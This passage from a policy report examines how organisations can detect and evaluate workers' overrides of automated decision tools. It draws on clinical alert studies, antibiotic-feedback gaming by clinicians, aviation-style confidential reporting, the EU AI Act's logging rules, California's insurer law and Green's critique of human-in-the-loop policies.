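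Workers can also report their own overrides in confidence. The best-known model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe unsafe situations, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. NASA does not license or punish pilots, so it is easier for them to be frank.

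A similar system for welfare offices might receive a report that staff enter the office's own address for homeless clients because the software would otherwise reject them. The report would reveal both the fault and the workaround. It wouldn't show how common the practice is, because 50 reports could come from an office with 50 such cases or 5,000. But the evaluator would now know to count the clients whose recorded address is the welfare office.

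The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Changed input | Ignored output | Bypassed step | Corrected draft | Recovers tool error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved output | Only if earlier entries survive | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Only with a check of the right answer |
| Field for reasons | Rarely | If the worker fills it in | If the worker fills it in | If the worker fills it in | No |
| Blind re-decision | If experts collect the facts again | Yes, with saved outputs | Rarely | With saved drafts and recordings of visits | Yes |
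| Silent running | No overrides to detect | No overrides to detect | No overrides to detect | No overrides to detect | Yes, where the right answer is known |
| Log and data searches | Patterns, seldom single cases | If the log includes outputs | Often | With saved drafts | No |
| Observation | Yes | Yes, especially if people talk | Yes | Yes | Rarely, because samples are small |
| Confidential reports | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | If someone reports it | No |

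Confidential reports and blind re-decision complement each other. Reports can explain a fault that the experts re-deciding the cases would see only as a wrong result, and re-decision can show whether the fault affects many people.

### What happens when reasons become mandatory

The best evidence on requiring reasons for overrides comes from doctors' offices in the United States, where researchers wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar illnesses. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial, describes an alert, based on fixed rules, that summarised the guideline and asked the clinician to type a justification for prescribing the drug. Prescribing it despite the alert was an override. Colleagues could read the justification in the patient's record, which would state that none had been given if the clinician left it blank.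 Clinicians who cancelled the prescription didn't have to write anything.

The pilot found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports that in a larger trial the requirement cut inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the control group. That trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. A year after the prompts ended, the clinicians who had received them no longer did significantly better than the control group. The requirement seems to have discouraged overrides while it was in force without changing clinicians' habits.

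Discouraging these overrides was probably a good thing, because antibiotics don't help with most of the illnesses involved. It would be harmful in an office where most overrides correct errors. In the office with 10,000 cases, workers fix 600 errors and spoil 92 correct outputs. If a mandatory reason deterred a fifth of both kinds of override, 120 more errors would go uncorrected and workers would spoil about 18 fewer outputs, for a net increase of about 102 wrong outcomes. To avoid a net increase, the share of harmful overrides deterred would have to be at least 6.5 times the share of corrective ones.

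There is some evidence that requiring a reason can discourage unnecessary overrides. Forecasters often make unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts. In an experiment reported in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), requiring people to record a reason for changing a forecast improved their accuracy. So did making the statistical forecast the default and requiring an explicit request to change it. The forecasts were of time series, such as sales figures, so it isn't clear that a rushed caseworker with a client in front of her would respond the same way.

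People can also fill mandatory fields with meaningless answers. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff chose no reason for 37.7 percent of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3 percent, which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed their own text for fewer than 1 in 200, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

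Part of the problem may be the options the menus offer. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The menu let them promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose, but its only option for a clinician who thought the advice was wrong was "other". Some explained their disagreement in free-text comments, and others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug.

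Comments like these can help people repair a tool if somebody reads them. *Why do users override alerts?* uses a large language model to summarise them, which would make it practical for a hospital to review thousands of comments. The summary will still leave out clinicians who wrote nothing.

Required fields can be accurate when they ask for a simple fact. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders* found that the reason clinicians gave for a prescription matched the diagnosis in the patient's chart 95.2 percent of the time. Bronchitis was one of the exceptions, and there the stated reason matched the chart less well than the ordinary billing codes did. The menu added "antibiotics typically not indicated" beside that option, and the researchers suspect that this put clinicians off choosing it, in which case a warning meant to improve prescribing made the record less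 accurate.

An office could ask officials for reasons in a random tenth of all decisions, including those that follow the tool. This could reduce both the work of explaining overrides and the deterrent to making them. An official who receives 40 recommendations a day would write about four explanations, however often she disagreed. She couldn't avoid the extra work by accepting a recommendation, and the evaluator would get some evidence about why officials agree with the tool.

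### How disagreement moves into the data

People who don't want to explain an override can change the data so that no override appears. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (Percival, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) describes something very similar at seven walk-in clinics run by the University of Iowa's health system. From November 2021 the clinics regularly sent staff figures on how often they prescribed antibiotics for conditions that never need them, and how they compared with their colleagues. Supervisors also discussed the results in staff reviews.

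The figures left out any visit for which staff had entered a diagnosis code for a condition that might need an antibiotic. Suppose a nurse sees 100 patients with colds and gives antibiotics to ten of them, a rate of 10 percent. If she adds a sinusitis code to five of those ten visits, her rate falls to 5 out of 95, or about 5 percent, although every patient gets the same treatment.

After the feedback began, use of the codes that counted toward it fell by 24 percent and kept falling by about 1 percent a month. Antibiotic prescribing across all visits fell by 8 percent at first, then began to rise again. In interviews, some staff admitted changing their codes. One physician assistant said, "I've only changed how I play the computer game."

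Some of the change may have been honest. Percival and colleagues note that the feedback could have taught people to choose the correct code more often, and the COVID-19 pandemic changed which illnesses patients had. The clinics also differ from the cases in this report because they measured prescribing, not overrides of an automated tool. But a caseworker would face much the same temptation if her manager counted how often she disagreed with a score that depends on her own entries.

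One remedy is to measure something that recoding can't change. *Implementing with intention* recommends a single prescribing rate that covers respiratory conditions whether or not they need antibiotics, so a clinician gains nothing by recoding a patient from one group to the other. But a clinician who sees many patients with pneumonia will have a high rate for good reason, so comparisons between clinicians need to allow for how ill their patients are.

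*Clinicians' Reasons for Non-Visit-Based, No-Infectious-Diagnosis-Documented Antibiotic Prescribing* also suggests measuring overall antibiotic use, since counts limited to particular diagnoses or in-person visits miss many prescriptions. It further argues that prescribing an antibiotic without documenting a good reason is functionally the same as prescribing one inappropriately. That rule may be useful in a campaign against overprescribing, but it would be a poor way to evaluate overrides because it counts every undocumented correction as an error.

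### Protecting people who report

Workers will be reluctant to report an override if their employer can use the report against them. US aviation protects people who file reports in two ways. Rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using a confidential report to NASA in a case against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will usually waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

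The aviation system's waiver covers only inadvertent violations, such as those of a pilot who misheard an altitude. The same rule would not protect a caseworker who deliberately typed a false address, so an office that copied it unchanged would leave out most of the overrides it wanted to hear about. The office could instead protect people who promptly disclose an entry they made to get round a fault, and exclude those who did it for money or to favour a friend.

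Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, reports that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations are confidential, and lawyers generally can't obtain them for a lawsuit. The Act doesn't protect the patient's original medical record. A nurse could therefore explain in such a report why she scanned a copied barcode, but the misleading scan would remain available as evidence.

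No published trial seems to have tested whether protections like these lead people to report more overrides. The case for them rests mainly on aviation, where a report rarely requires someone to admit to falsifying a record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on recording and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to decide on public benefits, jobs and asylum. These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

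Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article lists what the log must contain, including who checked the result. For other systems it has no such list, and it does not expressly require a record of each override.

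Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not require them to record their overrides.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on sale, including data that deployers may supply.

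An unrecorded override could go unnoticed at every stage, even if everyone follows the logging rules. Suppose a welfare office uses a machine-learning model to judge who qualifies for a benefit, and a caseworker changes a date to get the result she wants. The system logs the false date and a normal decision. The office keeps the log, and the provider receives it and finds nothing wrong.

If the caseworker openly rejected the model's output instead, the log might show it, depending on what the provider chose to record. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could still be too short. The Allegheny glitch lasted two and a half years, and the Swedish researchers needed up to a year to see who found work. An office that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have the tool's outputs when the outcomes are known.

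The Act also leaves out many of the tools that workers override. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not apply to Ontario's welfare software or to a simple drug alert. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but that protection is designed for someone who exposes an employer's violation and does much less for a worker who wants to admit to her own false entry.

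The Act could still make overrides easier to find. Articles 12 and 72 give a provider good reason to save each output alongside the final decision, and a deployer could ask for this feature when it buys the system. But a provider that wanted to log as little as possible could probably omit it.

### California's rule for health insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to state-regulated health plans and insurers. It bars algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and the requesting clinician's recommendation. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review its performance.

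The law would allow a tool to approve care on its own, so it protects patients from wrongful denials more than it protects insurers from unnecessary costs. That priority is reasonable because a patient who goes untreated usually has more to lose. But the law doesn't require the insurer to record the tool's recommendation alongside the physician's decision. A review based only on final decisions could credit the tool with corrections that physicians made, and the physicians' signatures wouldn't show which of them had read the file.

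It probably would not have helped Frances Walter, the naviHealth patient, either, because federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage plans like hers.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws like these assume that a person who can override a tool will make it safer. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that this assumption does harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists the three approaches he identified: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasising human discretion and requiring meaningful human input.

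Green objects that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools seem acceptable without fixing them. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm on its own can point to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green still held this view of oversight in practice when the *Financial Times* quoted him in February 2025, pointing out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

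He proposes regulating the institution instead of relying on the individual worker. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The best reply is that oversight sometimes works, depending on conditions an agency can change. Green himself accepts that hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's faulty scores. They had enough time, information the tool had missed, and the authority to disagree. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* recommends checking whether people have enough time to examine outputs, testing whether they still notice failures after long use, and monitoring over-reliance after launch. An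 agency could run such a test by putting known errors into practice cases and counting how many its staff catch.

This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't justify laws that only require a person to be present. It supports Green's demand for evidence. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green would keep the tool out of use until the agency can justify it. This position is easiest to defend for a new tool that could do serious harm. If a tool is already in use, removing workers' power to override it while waiting for evidence could leave people with no protection from its errors.

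Green's proposal also depends on good records of overrides. In a trial, workers might fix most of a tool's mistakes without recording the fixes, and the agency could then present the low error rate in outcomes to the public as proof that the algorithm is accurate.

Measuring the tool alone isn't enough either. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, prove that someone who chooses an algorithm without considering how its overseers will act can choose the wrong one, even if the overseers are allowed to change only a small share of its recommendations. Suppose tool A gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, but its errors are subtle and workers fix only 10. Tool B gets 80 wrong, but its errors are obvious and workers fix 60. An agency that compared only the tools' error rates would choose A, even though 50 cases would end wrongly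 with A and 20 with B, assuming workers don't change any correct outputs.

The agency would therefore need to save both tools' outputs, have experts decide a sample of the cases again, and see which errors workers fix under normal time pressure. It would also need to repeat this after launch. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated, and list override patterns among the things hospitals should monitor. A one-time public review would not detect a data feed that breaks two years later, or a heavier caseload that leaves workers too little time to notice the fault.
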